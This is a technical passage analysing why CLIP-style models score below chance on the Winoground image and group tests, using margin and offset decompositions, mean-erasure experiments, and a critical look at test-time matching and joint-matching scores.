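Other researchers have since run CLIP on the same 400 items. CLIP comes in several versions, so a fair comparison needs the same one. Diwan and colleagues report using the version with the ViT-B/32 image network, as in the original paper. Bhattacharya lists the same version, and Anudeep and Poddar say they used OpenAI's public release of it.

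| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrush and colleagues, 2022 | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Diwan and colleagues, 2022 | 27.50 | 12.00 | 9.50 |
| Bhattacharya, 2026 | 30.8 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| Anudeep and Poddar, 2026 | 31.00 | 11.25 | 9.00 |

Every run used the same items, so these differences must come from how each team ran the model, not from sampling error. The software may have resized images or rounded numbers differently, and a tiny change can turn a pass into a failure when two similarities are nearly equal. None of the papers explains the discrepancy. Diwan and colleagues also obtained lower scores than the original paper for LXMERT and the smaller version of UNITER, whose group score fell from 10.00% to 7.25%, a difference of 11 items.

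The reruns affect the text result most. CLIP's text score is 2.8 standard errors above chance in the most favourable run but only 1.2 above in the least favourable, so the claim that it beats chance on text depends partly on whose run one uses. In all four runs, the image score is at least six standard errors below chance and the group score is at least 3.8 below.

Results for other versions of CLIP are not reruns, even when the label looks the same. Anudeep and Poddar also tested a ViT-B/32 model from LAION, an organisation that publishes open training data and models. It has the same design as OpenAI's model but was trained on different data. Its text score is 35.00%, 4 points higher than OpenAI's, and both models have an image score of 11.25%.

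## How a model falls below chance

CLIP's similarity scores favour the correct pairing on most items, so its image score of 11% does not mean that it tends to match captions with the wrong photographs. The image score is low because one photograph often scores higher than the other with both captions, and this difference is usually larger than the one that depends on word order. In November 2026, Anudeep and Poddar showed how to separate the two effects and measured them in five models.

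### One margin and two offsets

Their method replaces each photograph's two similarity scores with an average and half a difference:

a_i = (s_i0 + s_i1)/2

b_i = (s_i0 − s_i1)/2

The average a_i is high if photograph i scores well with both captions. The sign of b_i shows which caption scores higher with it: positive for C0, negative for C1. A model that chooses the right caption for both photographs therefore has a positive b0 and a negative b1. The matching margin combines them:

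m = b0 − b1 = (s00 + s11 − s01 − s10)/2

This is half the amount by which the correct pairing's total exceeds the swapped pairing's total.

The original scores are s_i0 = a_i + b_i and s_i1 = a_i − b_i. Putting these into the image test gives one condition for each caption:

- C0 scores higher with its own photograph if a0 + b0 > a1 + b1, which means m > a1 − a0.
- C1 scores higher with its own photograph if a1 − b1 > a0 − b0, which means m > a0 − a1.

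The right-hand sides are the same number with opposite signs, so an item passes the image test exactly when m > |a0 − a1|. This difference between the two photographs' averages is the image offset.

The text test requires b0 > 0 and b1 < 0. Since m = b0 − b1, these conditions are equivalent to m > −(b0 + b1) and m > b0 + b1, so an item passes the text test exactly when m > |b0 + b1|. The quantity |b0 + b1| is the caption offset, the difference between the two captions' average scores.

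In the mug item, the first photograph has scores of 0.30 and 0.29, which average 0.295, and the second has scores of 0.25 and 0.26, which average 0.255. The half-differences are 0.005 and −0.005, so the margin is 0.01, the image offset is 0.04 and the caption offset is 0.

| Score | An item passes if | Mug item |
|---|---|---|
| Text | m exceeds the caption offset | 0.01 > 0: passes |
| Image | m exceeds the image offset | 0.01 < 0.04: fails |
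| Group | m exceeds both offsets | fails |
| Joint matching | m is positive | 0.01 > 0: passes |

The item fails the image test because the first photograph scores 0.04 higher than the second on average. If both of the first photograph's scores were 0.04 lower, the item would pass all four tests, although the change would give the model no new information about mugs and grass.

### What a model with no knowledge would score

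These conditions let us calculate how far below chance a model with no skill at the task could fall. The calculation is only an illustration and does not appear in Anudeep and Poddar's paper. Suppose a model's margins are random and follow a bell curve centred on zero. Its image offsets, counted as positive when the first photograph scores higher, follow an independent bell curve that is r times as wide.

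Imagine each item as a point on a graph, with its margin as the height and its image offset divided by r as the horizontal position. Both now have the same spread, so the points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. An item passes the image test if its height is more than r times its horizontal distance from the centre. This puts it inside a wedge that extends by an angle of arctan(1/r) on either side of straight up. The wedge covers 2 × arctan(1/r) of the full circle of 2π, so the expected image score is

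arctan(1/r)/π

At r = 1, the arctangent is π/4 and the score is 25%. At r = 3, it is about 10%.

The text score follows the same formula, with q, the relative spread of the caption offsets, in place of r. In three dimensions, the same reasoning gives a group score of

arcsin(1/√((1 + r²)(1 + q²)))/π

When r = q = 1, this equals arcsin(1/2)/π, or 1/6, the usual chance level. Four independent random numbers give r = q = 1 because their margins and both kinds of offset have equal spread.

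| r (spread of image offsets relative to margins) | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) | Joint matching score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 10.2 | 7.2 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 6.3 | 4.4 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 25.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 50.0 |

The table keeps q at 1. Its row for r = 3 is close to CLIP's results in the original paper, which were 30.75% for text, 10.50% for image and 8.00% for group. A model with no ability to tell the correct pairing from the swapped one could therefore get CLIP's published results, except for a few points of text score.

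### Why reversing the scores would not help

A below-chance image score isn't necessarily evidence of knowledge, unlike a student's 10% on a true-or-false test, which becomes 90% if every answer is reversed. Reversing the sign of all four similarities turns m into −m but leaves the size of the image offset the same. In the mug item, the second photograph would then score higher with both captions, so the item would still fail.

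An ignorant model's margins are as likely to be negative as positive, so one with r = 3 would score about 10% before and after its scores are reversed. In most items it fails, it picks the right image for one caption and the wrong image for the other. Reversing the scores swaps which choice is right, so the model still fails the item.

A model with reversed knowledge would have negative margins on most items, and its joint matching score would be well below 50%, whereas CLIP's is well above 50%.

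### Five models measured

Anudeep and Poddar calculated the margins and offsets for three versions of CLIP and two of SigLIP on all 400 items.

| Model | Joint matching score (%) | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) | Image failures with a positive margin (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 64.50 | 31.00 | 11.25 | 9.00 | 60.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION) | 66.25 | 35.00 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 62.0 |
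| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 65.50 | 28.25 | 10.50 | 7.25 | 61.5 |
| SigLIP-base | 67.25 | 33.00 | 13.00 | 10.25 | 62.4 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 70.00 | 37.25 | 16.50 | 12.25 | 64.1 |

The last column shows that 60% to 64% of the items that failed the image test had a positive margin no larger than the image offset. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, this was 213 of 355 failures.

That share is less impressive than it looks, because about 44% of an ignorant model's image failures would also have a positive margin if r = 3. Such a model would pass about 10% of items and have positive margins on another 40%. The joint matching score is better evidence that the models do more than guess, since guessing gets 50%. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 had a positive margin on 258 of 400 items, and Anudeep and Poddar calculate that the chance of guessing at least that many is less than one in a hundred million.

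Combining their counts gives a fuller comparison with guessing:

| Result for an item | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Four random numbers (expected) | Ignorant model with r = 3 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes text and image | 36 | 67 | 29 |
| Passes text only | 88 | 33 | 71 |
| Passes image only | 9 | 33 | 12 |
| Positive margin, but fails both | 125 | 67 | 88 |
| Margin not positive | 142 | 200 | 200 |

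CLIP resembles the ignorant model with large image offsets much more than it resembles four random numbers. The main difference from the ignorant model is that CLIP has 58 fewer items in the last row. This gives CLIP 58 more positive margins, but most are too small to exceed both offsets, so its knowledge hardly raises its group score.

The bell-curve calculation also gives a rough size for CLIP's offsets. To reproduce CLIP's text, image and joint matching scores, the spread of the image offsets must be about four times that of the margins, and the spread of the caption offsets about 1.3 times. These values imply a group score of about 7.4%, fairly close to the actual 9.0%.

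### Why the image score is lower than the text score

In a dual encoder, every similarity is the product of an image vector and a caption vector, so the margin and the signed offsets are products too:

m = (I0 − I1) · (C0 − C1)/2

image offset = (I0 − I1) · (C0 + C1)/2

caption offset = (I0 + I1) · (C0 − C1)/2

The two captions in an item use the same words, so their vectors are likely to be close together and C0 − C1 is likely to be short. This reduces the margin and the caption offset but not the image offset, which depends on the sum of the caption vectors. The two photographs can differ in background, lighting, framing and how much of the picture the mug takes up, and any of these differences may bring one photograph closer to the content that both captions share. The image offset, unlike the caption offset, is therefore large compared with the margin.

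The formulas are exact, but the claim that Winoground's captions lie closer together than its photographs is an inference. Garg and Shani (2026) report related measurements for the same version of CLIP in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*. They generated captions from descriptions of photographs, changed one detail in each, and compared the representations of the old and new captions. The cosine similarity averaged 0.992 when they replaced a spatial relation, such as "on" with "beneath", and 0.943 when they changed a colour. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.992 are only 0.13 apart. But these captions contained up to five sentences, so changing one word had less influence than a swap in a short Winoground caption. The changes also replaced words instead of reordering them, as Winoground does.

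Caption length within Winoground offers another clue. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023) reports average results for four models:

| Captions | Text score (%) | Image score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 30.8 | 10.3 |
| Five words or fewer | 47.2 | 20.4 |
| More than ten words | 18.5 | 3.4 |

*Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* attributes the decline to text networks that handle more complex captions less well. Closer caption vectors could explain why the image score falls more steeply, to a sixth of its level on short captions. They can't explain the lower text score, because they would shrink the margin and the caption offset together, so long captions must also make it harder for the models to detect which caption fits.

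### Changing how much the images differ

If dissimilar photographs cause the gap, it should shrink when the two images in an item are nearly identical. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Similarity for Vision-Language Foundation Models*, built a benchmark called EqBen from such images. Three of its five parts use frames from the same video, one uses scenes rendered by a graphics program, and one uses pictures from an image generator. The results for CLIP ViT-B/32 were:

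| Part of EqBen | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking videos | 49.48 | 51.10 | 36.50 |
| Before and after an event in a video | 12.57 | 20.12 | 4.47 |
| Everyday actions in videos | 13.91 | 8.72 | 3.32 |
| Rendered scenes | 20.56 | 21.29 | 9.66 |
| Generated pictures | 89.16 | 86.05 | 78.98 |

The image score is higher than the text score in three parts. Where the text score is higher, as is usual, the largest gap is about 5 points, compared with 20 on Winoground. In the second row, even the text score is well below chance. The formulas would predict this for nearly identical images, because a short I0 − I1 reduces the margin and the image offset but not the caption offset.

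In *VisMin*, Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) tested one larger version of CLIP on several benchmarks. The model's text and image scores were 27.5% and 11.0% on Winoground, 35.7% and 33.6% on EqBen, and 52.1% and 47.1% on their own VisMin set, in which only one aspect of each image changes. The comparison is only suggestive, because many captions in EqBen and VisMin differ in their words, not just in word order.

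VisMin's 622 items on spatial relations are closer to Winoground than the rest of the benchmark. They swap the positions of two objects, such as a plate of cookies and a cup of coffee, in both the caption and the image. CLIP ViT-B/32 had a text score of 8.2%, an image score of 4.3% and a group score of 0.5%, which is three items. In each item, the two captions are very similar, and so are the two images. The margin is the product of both differences, while each offset contains only one of them. When both differences are small, the margin should be much smaller than either offset, and the text and image scores should both fall below chance. Awal and colleagues suggest that biases in the models may be the cause, but they do not specify which biases.

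The benchmark *BIVLC*, by contrast, pairs a photograph with a computer-generated image in every item. CLIP's image score was 52.4%, 23 points below its text score, although people did slightly better at choosing images (93.0%) than captions (90.4%). Miranda and colleagues also found lower image scores than text scores for every other model they tested, though the gap was small for Open CapPa. A difference in style between photographs and generated images could create large image offsets, but nobody has tested whether it caused this gap.

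### Earlier explanations of the gap

Thrush and colleagues noted in 2022 that every model did worse at choosing images than at choosing captions, and that earlier studies had found the same in ordinary image search. They suggested that the text networks might be stronger, or that text might have different biases. The suggestion about biases is close to the later explanation based on offsets. The relative strength of the text networks is harder to test with these scores, because a margin depends on both networks. However, Diwan and colleagues found that CLIP's text vectors contain some information that separates the swapped captions.

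Thrush and colleagues also checked one possible source of caption offsets, a preference for captions to which a language model assigns a higher probability. The correlations between caption probability and the models' similarity scores were tiny, at most 0.07 in absolute value.

Research on image search has documented a more general form of image offset. *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (2024) reports that CLIP gives some images high similarities with a wide range of captions. When CLIP searched a collection of COCO photographs, it returned many images as the match for more than 100 captions each. The paper corrects for this by estimating each image's general advantage from a set of reference captions and subtracting it from the image's scores.

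The most direct evidence from training comes from EqBen's creators. They trained two models with an extra penalty, which for similar image-caption pairs enforces these equalities:

s00 − s01 = s11 − s10

s00 − s10 = s11 − s01

Wang and colleagues introduced the penalty to make similarity change by equal amounts for equal changes in meaning. In terms of averages and half-differences, the first equation sets the caption offset to zero and the second the image offset. The researchers compared the penalty with ordinary further training, using the captioned photographs in Flickr30k for both.

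| Model and training | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIBER, ordinary training | 51.24 | 26.49 | 23.00 |
| FIBER, with penalty | 51.49 | 31.49 | 27.50 |
| METER, ordinary training | 43.50 | 20.75 | 14.75 |
| METER, with penalty | 44.99 | 22.75 | 18.75 |

FIBER passed the image test on about 20 more items and the text test on only one more. This is what one would expect if its image offsets shrank but its caption choices did not improve. METER's results are less clear, since its text and image scores rose by similar amounts.

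Changing the scoring method also helps mainly with choosing the right image. In a 2025 paper, Miranda and colleagues left CLIP and SigLIP 2 unchanged but compared parts of each caption with overlapping sections of the image. Most of the improvement across their benchmarks was in image choice, although CLIP's results on Winoground became slightly worse.

### Photographs from the same shoot

Winoground has its own set of similar images, the 23 "series" items. Most models had a group score of 0 on them. The best model, VinVL, passed 3 items, while the crowd workers passed 21.

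| | Text score (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 95.65 | 91.30 | 91.30 |
| VinVL | 34.78 | 17.39 | 13.04 |
| ViLT | 26.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| FLAVA (matching) | 17.39 | 8.70 | 0.00 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 8.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| UNITER (large) | 4.35 | 8.70 | 0.00 |

Thrush and colleagues suspect that the image networks are too weak to tell such similar photographs apart, so the models rely on a general preference for one image or one caption. The image vectors would then be so close together that the margin almost disappears, and the remaining offset would decide the result.

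Similar photographs should lower the text score in particular, because they leave the caption offset intact. The average text score of the 19 versions falls from 26.0% on the whole dataset to 14.9% on these items. But the average image score also falls by about half, from 9.9% to 4.8%, even though smaller image offsets should have protected it. With 23 items, that drop is from about two passes per model to one, so the series items can't settle whether similar photographs narrow the gap between the text and image scores.

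### Removing what the captions share

Anudeep and Poddar tested the role of image offsets directly with a procedure they call mean-erasure. It leaves the model unchanged and alters only the image vectors used for scoring:

1. Average the item's two caption vectors. For the mug item, the result represents roughly what the captions have in common, such as the presence of a mug and grass.
2. Remove from each image vector the part that points in the direction of this average.
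3. Scale the shortened image vectors back to length 1 and calculate the four similarities again.

The procedure never changes which caption scores higher for a photograph. The two caption vectors have equal length, so their average is at right angles to the difference between them:

(C0 + C1) · (C0 − C1) = |C0|² − |C1|² = 0

Removing the average therefore takes away nothing that separates the captions. It reduces a_i to zero for both photographs and leaves b_i as it was. Before the rescaling in step 3, the mug item's scores become:

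| | C0 (mug in grass) | C1 (grass in mug) |
|---|---|---|
| **I0** (mug in grass) | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| **I1** (grass in mug) | −0.005 | 0.005 |

The item now passes every test. So does any item that passes the text test, because b0 is then positive and b1 negative. This makes b0 higher than b1 in the first column and −b1 higher than −b0 in the second. Rescaling can't change this, because it never changes a number's sign. An item that fails the text test still fails it, so the new group score always equals the old text score.

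The group score of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 rose from 9% to 31%. All five models gained between 21 and 27 points, and SigLIP-SO400M had the highest result at 37.25%. CLIP gained more on object swaps (7.8% to 35.5%) than on relation swaps (6.0% to 22.7%). On the 26 items with both kinds of swap, the score rose from 42.3% to 80.8%.

However, the new scores have different chance levels. Once the image offset is gone, four independent random numbers would pass the image test half the time and the text and group tests a quarter of the time. CLIP's new group score of 31% is only 6 points above chance, the same margin its text score had before. A model that scored pairs at random would also gain from mean-erasure. The rise from 9% to 31% measures how many items CLIP had failed because of the image offsets, and CLIP is no better at distinguishing word order than before.

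Anudeep and Poddar also removed the shared part gradually:

| Portion removed (%) | Image score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 9.0 |
| 50 | 18.0 | 13.8 |
| 80 | 30.8 | 21.0 |
| 90 | 42.0 | 27.8 |
| 100 | 64.5 | 31.0 |

Apart from the small effect of rescaling, removing 90% of the shared part leaves a tenth of the image offset. Removing that last tenth raises the image score by another 22.5 points, so on about 90 items CLIP's margin was positive but less than a tenth of the original offset. With a tenth of the offset left, the bell-curve estimate predicts an image score of about 52%, but the actual score is 42%, so CLIP evidently has more extremely small margins than a bell curve would produce.

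### Corrections that failed

Mean-erasure requires both captions to score either one. Anudeep and Poddar looked for a correction that could score a caption on its own, but most of their attempts had no effect or made CLIP worse.

| Change to CLIP ViT-B/32 | Text score (%) | Group score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 9.0 |
| Remove the average of the item's own captions | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Remove the average of an unrelated pair of captions | 24.0 | 7.0 |
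| Remove a phrase that lists the first caption's nouns | 25.5 | 7.25 |
| Adjust each image by its similarity to 4,126 fixed captions | 31.0 | 9.75 |
| Rescale the image and caption vectors | 20.8 | 1.8 |

The unrelated captions are a control, and removing their directions didn't raise the score, so removing an arbitrary caption direction isn't enough. The result for nouns is more surprising, because a phrase such as "a photo of a mug and grass" should contain much of what the two captions share. But the phrase isn't exactly at right angles to the difference between the captions, so removing it disturbs the caption choices, as the lower text score shows. Removing it probably also leaves some of the image offset, and the margins are so small that even a tenth of the offset is enough to fail many items.

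Like the remedy from image search, the adjustment with fixed captions penalizes images that score well with captions in general. It gained only 0.75 points, which could easily be luck. Most of the image offset in Winoground therefore seems to depend on the subject of the item. For example, one photograph may be a better picture of a mug and some grass without CLIP favouring it for every caption.

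A scoring formula trained on ColorSwap, a similar test about colours, also gained at most 0.75 points. The only partial success came from replacing the item's captions with those closest to each image in a collection of Winoground's own 800 captions. The group score reached 14.5% with two captions, but was 10.5% with four and 8.75% with sixteen. The collection included the item's original pair, so the two closest captions may often have been the ones that were supposed to be withheld.

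### The items that still fail

After mean-erasure, CLIP ViT-B/32 still fails the group test on 276 of the 400 items (69%). In each of these, at least one photograph scores at least as high with the wrong caption as with the right one. The captions in one such item differ in who kisses whom, and those in another differ in whether there are more skiers or more snowboarders. No correction that keeps each photograph's caption ranking can fix these items, so the original text score is an upper limit on the group score such corrections can achieve.

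Reversing the roles of images and captions helps very little. Removing the average of the two images from each caption raises the group score to the old image score, 11.25%. Only 9 failing items then pass, compared with 88 under the original procedure, and 267 items fail under both procedures.

Offsets still cause some of the remaining failures. Of the 276 items, 134 have a positive margin but fail because the caption offset is at least as large. Wang and colleagues give an example from FIBER in which one picture shows two clocks and the other shows three. The picture of two clocks scored 3.79 with its own caption and 3.83 with the caption about three. The picture of three clocks scored 1.81 higher with its own caption than with the other. The margin was therefore 0.885 and the caption offset 0.925, so the item failed the text test even though the correct pairing had a much higher total.

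The other 142 items have no positive margin, so CLIP's four scores don't favor the correct pairing. CLIP would still get these items wrong if both offsets were removed.

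## Scoring the best overall pairing instead

If CLIP's similarity scores usually favour the correct pairing, the group score may be the wrong measure. In their paper on test-time matching (released in October 2025 and published at ICLR 2026), Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score understates what models can do, and they score the best overall pairing instead. This raises a SigLIP model's Winoground score from 10% to 67% without any change to the model, but guessing also scores much higher. GPT-4.1 appears to overtake people on the new measure, but its lead disappears when people are scored the same way.

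### One total instead of four comparisons

Zhu and colleagues' measure, GroupMatch, is the joint matching score. An item passes if the correct pairing has the highest total similarity, which for two images and two captions means

s00 + s11 > s01 + s10

A clear preference on one photograph can therefore outweigh a small mistake on the other, as in FIBER's item with the clocks.

With k images and k captions, the group score requires 2k² − 2k inequalities to hold. GroupMatch only requires the correct pairing to have the highest total score among the k! possible pairings, so random scores pass with probability 1/k!. With three of each, this is 1/6, compared with 1/60 for the group score.

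A procedure called SimpleMatch turns a good joint matching score into a good group score:

1. For each item, pick the pairing with the higher total.
2. Train the model on that pairing until all four comparisons agree with it.

After training, an item passes the group test if the model picked the correct pairing and fails all four comparisons if it picked the swapped one. The group score after training therefore equals the joint matching score before it, which Zhu and colleagues report as the SimpleMatch result. Neither step uses the answer key. However, Zhu and colleagues calculate that the procedure would also raise the expected group score from 16.67% to 50% for a model that assigns random numbers.

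### Training on the model's own answers

Test-time matching goes further by letting a model learn from the pairings it is most confident about. Each round has four steps:

1. The model picks a pairing for every item.
2. The program keeps the items where the chosen pairing's total beats the other total by at least a set threshold.
3. The model trains on the chosen pairings for those items as if they were correct.
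4. The threshold falls, and the updated model starts the next round.

The first threshold typically selects 15% to 30% of the items, and the last selects more than 90%. On Winoground, the dual encoders went through ten rounds, each with 30 passes over the selected items.

The threshold starts high because confident pairings are more often right. SigLIP-B16, a small version of SigLIP, initially picks the wrong pairing for 132 of the 400 items, and training on all 400 pairings at the start would reinforce those mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, the model reached 72.5% with a falling threshold and 70.1% with a constant one. With a threshold that rose from zero, it stayed at its initial 67.0% because it had fitted all its initial answers in the first round.

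Most of the improvement comes early. SigLIP-B16 reached 71.5% in a three-round run and 71.9% in a five-round run. When the researchers used the answer key to admit only correct pairings to the training set, the model came close to the human score, so wrong pairings seem to be the main limit on the method.

### The results on Winoground

The first column of results below gives the ordinary group score, and the other two give joint matching scores. SmolVLM is a small generative model with 256 million parameters.

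| Model | Group score (%) | Joint matching score (%) | Joint matching after self-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | 60.00 | 65.44 |
| SmolVLM | 7.25 | 61.75 | 63.38 |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | 67.00 | 72.50 |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00 | 69.50 | 72.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 | not tested |

Anudeep and Poddar's measurements support the second column. Their SigLIP-base model had a group score of 10.25%, the same as SigLIP-B16's, and a joint matching score of 67.25%, which differs from SigLIP-B16's by one item.

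SigLIP-B16 got about 22 more items right after self-training. The standard deviation of its results over four runs was only 0.64 points, but this reflects randomness in the training, not the choice of test items.

The pattern is similar on two other tests with pairs of images and captions. On ColorSwap, CLIP-B16 had a group score of 12.00%, a joint matching score of 77.67% and a score of 85.75% after self-training. On MMVP-VLM, a test of visual details, the figures were 5.19%, 72.59% and 80.19%. Zhu and colleagues report that SigLIP-B16 surpassed GPT-4.1 on MMVP-VLM after self-training, by 89.44% to 88.52%. That test has 135 items, so the lead is about one item, and GPT-4.1 had no self-training.

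### Correcting for chance

The jump from 10.25% to 67.00% combines two measures with different chance levels. A standard correction puts them on a common scale, where 0 is the chance level and 100 is a perfect score:

corrected score = 100 × (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

For SigLIP-B16's joint matching score, this gives 100 × (67 − 50) / 50 = 34.

| Model | Group score, corrected | Joint matching score, corrected | After self-training, corrected |
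|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | −11.3 | 20.0 | 30.9 |
| SmolVLM | −11.3 | 23.5 | 26.8 |
| SigLIP-B16 | −7.7 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| SigLIP-L16 | −4.4 | 39.0 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7 | 82.8 | not tested |

A model would get a corrected score of 34 if it reliably chose the right pairing for 136 items and chose at random for the other 264. For CLIP-B16, the equivalent is 80 reliable choices and 320 random ones. This only illustrates the size of the effect, since real models' scores favor one pairing by varying amounts and the items don't divide cleanly into these two groups.

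The correction also reverses the order of SigLIP-B16 and GPT-4V. Zhu and colleagues write that SigLIP-B16's 67% surpasses the previous Winoground record, a group score of 58.75% for GPT-4V with specially tuned prompts. GPT-4V's score has the usual chance level of 16.67%, so its corrected score is about 50, compared with 34 for SigLIP-B16.

Even so, these results confirm that dual encoders have some relevant information, since CLIP-B16's 60% is four standard errors above chance and SigLIP-B16's 67% is almost seven. That information need not be about word order, because the two photographs may differ in many other ways, as *CompoSET* warns. A model might connect the overall look of a burning vehicle with the phrase "truck fire" without working out how the words combine.

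### GPT-4.1 and people on the same measure

On Winoground's group score, people get 85.50% and GPT-4.1 gets 69.75%. The paper's claim that GPT-4.1 is the first model to surpass people compares the model's joint matching score, 91.38%, with the human group score.

Nobody has published a human joint matching score, but the original results are enough to set a minimum. An item that passes either the text test or the image test always passes joint matching, because both tests require a positive matching margin. The crowd workers passed the text test on 358 items, the image test on 354 and both on 342. They therefore passed at least one test on

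358 + 354 − 342 = 370 items

This makes the human joint matching score at least 92.5%, about one point above GPT-4.1's. That gap is too small to show that people are better at matching, but the claim that GPT-4.1 surpassed them no longer has any support.

### What the matcher is told

Joint matching also uses information that isn't available to the model when it computes a similarity score. The program that picks the pairing is given which two photographs and two captions form a set, and that each caption goes with exactly one photograph. Someone who asks a model whether a caption fits a single picture cannot supply this information.

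Zhu and colleagues ran two comparisons that help show how much scoring the overall pairing matters. In one, the program chose a caption for each photograph separately, so it could choose the same caption for both.

| Way of choosing | CLIP-B16 (%) | SigLIP-B16 (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caption for each photograph separately | 57.5 | 62.0 | 50 |
| The best one-to-one pairing | 60.0 | 67.0 | 50 |

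The first row must count individual photographs instead of whole items, because SigLIP-base passes the text test on only 33% of items. After the correction for chance, the one-to-one rule raises CLIP-B16 from 15 to 20 and SigLIP-B16 from 24 to 34. The benefit is real but much smaller than the jump from the group score suggests. Most of that jump comes from no longer requiring several comparisons to be right at once and from leaving out the choice between images.

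In the other comparison, the researchers removed the grouping and mixed all 800 photographs and 800 captions. An algorithm then found the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. SigLIP-B16 scored 44.38% and CLIP-B16 35.0%. According to the version submitted for review, these are the percentages of image-caption pairs matched correctly, so SigLIP-B16 matched 355 of the 800 photographs with the right caption. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with the 67% in the grouped test, which is a percentage of items.

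A random assignment would match one photograph correctly on average, so 355 is far above chance. But the task is now largely one of recognizing subjects, such as finding the photographs with a mug and some grass among hundreds of others. A model that always found the right two photographs for an item's captions, but guessed which was which, would score 50% on average. A model could therefore score 44.38% without any information about word order. Self-training on the ungrouped set raised SigLIP-B16 to 46.78%, still below 50%.

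ColorSwap gives clearer evidence. SigLIP-B16 scored 88.00% on it without the grouping and 92.00% after self-training. It could not have reached either score by recognizing the subjects and guessing which colour belonged to which.

### Learning from the test

In *Making AI smarter without more training data*, a news article from the researchers' university, Danelski (2026) writes that the method requires no new training data "beyond test questions". This exception matters because the model trains on the same 400 items it is scored on. An ordinary test score estimates how well a model would do on new items of the same kind. The score after self-training measures how well the model can adapt to a set of items it has received in full, in groups that people arranged.

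SigLIP-B16 must have learned something from the confident items that corrected its choices on others, because its score rose to 72.5%. If it had only memorized its initial choices, it would have stayed at 67.0%, as it did with the rising threshold.

Zhu and colleagues give further evidence from tests with one image and several captions. GroupMatch and the ordinary score are identical on these tests, so changing the measure cannot raise the result. They used SigLIP-B16 for SugarCrepe and CLIP-B32 for WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations such as "left of" and "under".

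| Test | Chance (%) | Before self-training (%) | After self-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, relation replaced | 50 | 70.48 | 76.23 |
| SugarCrepe, attributes swapped | 50 | 71.47 | 77.36 |
| SugarCrepe, objects swapped | 50 | 60.41 | 66.12 |
| SugarCrepe, attribute added | 50 | 83.67 | 88.95 |
| WhatsUp A | 25 | 30.58 | 56.80 |
| WhatsUp B | 25 | 30.88 | 49.94 |

These gains show that self-training does more than exploit a generous measure, but not that the model got better at relating words to pictures in every case. For questions with an added attribute, Anudeep and Poddar found that the shorter caption is right 99.1% of the time, and a model could learn to prefer shorter captions from its own confident answers. Length helps little when the wrong caption swaps two objects or attributes, but models that can't see the image also do well on swapped captions. WhatsUp A, where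 CLIP's corrected score rises from about 7 to 42, is better evidence that the method can work.

The researchers also rearranged WhatsUp into items with two images and two captions. Each set tests a single spatial contrast:

| Contrast | Group score (%) | Joint matching score (%) | After self-training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: left or right | 0 | 40.78 | 95.87 |
| A: on or under | 3.88 | 78.64 | 99.03 |
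| B: left or right | 0 | 55.88 | 82.84 |
| B: in front or behind | 0 | 47.06 | 66.67 |

The first row is odd because CLIP initially picked the correct pairing for only 42 of 103 items, which is below chance, yet training on its own answers brought it to almost 96%. The confident answers must have been right more often than the rest. But every item in this set depends on the same contrast between left and right, so a model that learned any consistent rule for it would get nearly all the items right or nearly all of them wrong. The outcome could depend heavily on which few items CLIP trained on first.

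The choice of settings makes this more concerning. Zhu and colleagues used different starting thresholds, learning rates and schedules for different models and tests, and sometimes went outside their recommended range of thresholds because the results were better. For the left-or-right set in the first row, they also cropped the images at random during training. Choosing settings by their results lets the answer key influence the scores, even though training never uses the key. On Winoground, three different starting thresholds all improved SigLIP-B16, so careful tuning probably doesn't explain that gain, though it may have increased it.

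### Which score is faithful

Zhu and colleagues became more critical of the group score between versions of their paper. In the version submitted for review, they say there is "nothing wrong" with using it and call the difference between the two measures an "arbitrage opportunity". In the published version, they say that the group score "imposes unnecessary constraints" and can count correct matches as wrong. They present GroupMatch as the more faithful measure, arguing that SimpleMatch can turn any correct match into a group pass.

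This argument is weak because SimpleMatch does the same for a correct guess. The extra training makes the model's four scores agree with whichever pairing the program chose. The original model failed those comparisons, and passing them after the extra training doesn't mean the failures were errors in the scoring.

Other researchers have not replaced the group score. *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) still requires correct choices in both directions. Anudeep and Poddar treat joint matching and the image score as tests of different properties and recommend reporting both when analysing failures.

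The group score's extra conditions mean that an item passes exactly when both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. A program could then judge each pairing separately and get all four right by accepting those above some cut-off and rejecting those below it. No such cut-off exists for the mug item, where the correct pairings score 0.30 and 0.26 and the wrong ones 0.29 and 0.25. Any cut-off low enough to accept the grass-in-mug caption with its own photograph, at 0.26, would also accept it with the wrong one, at 0.29.

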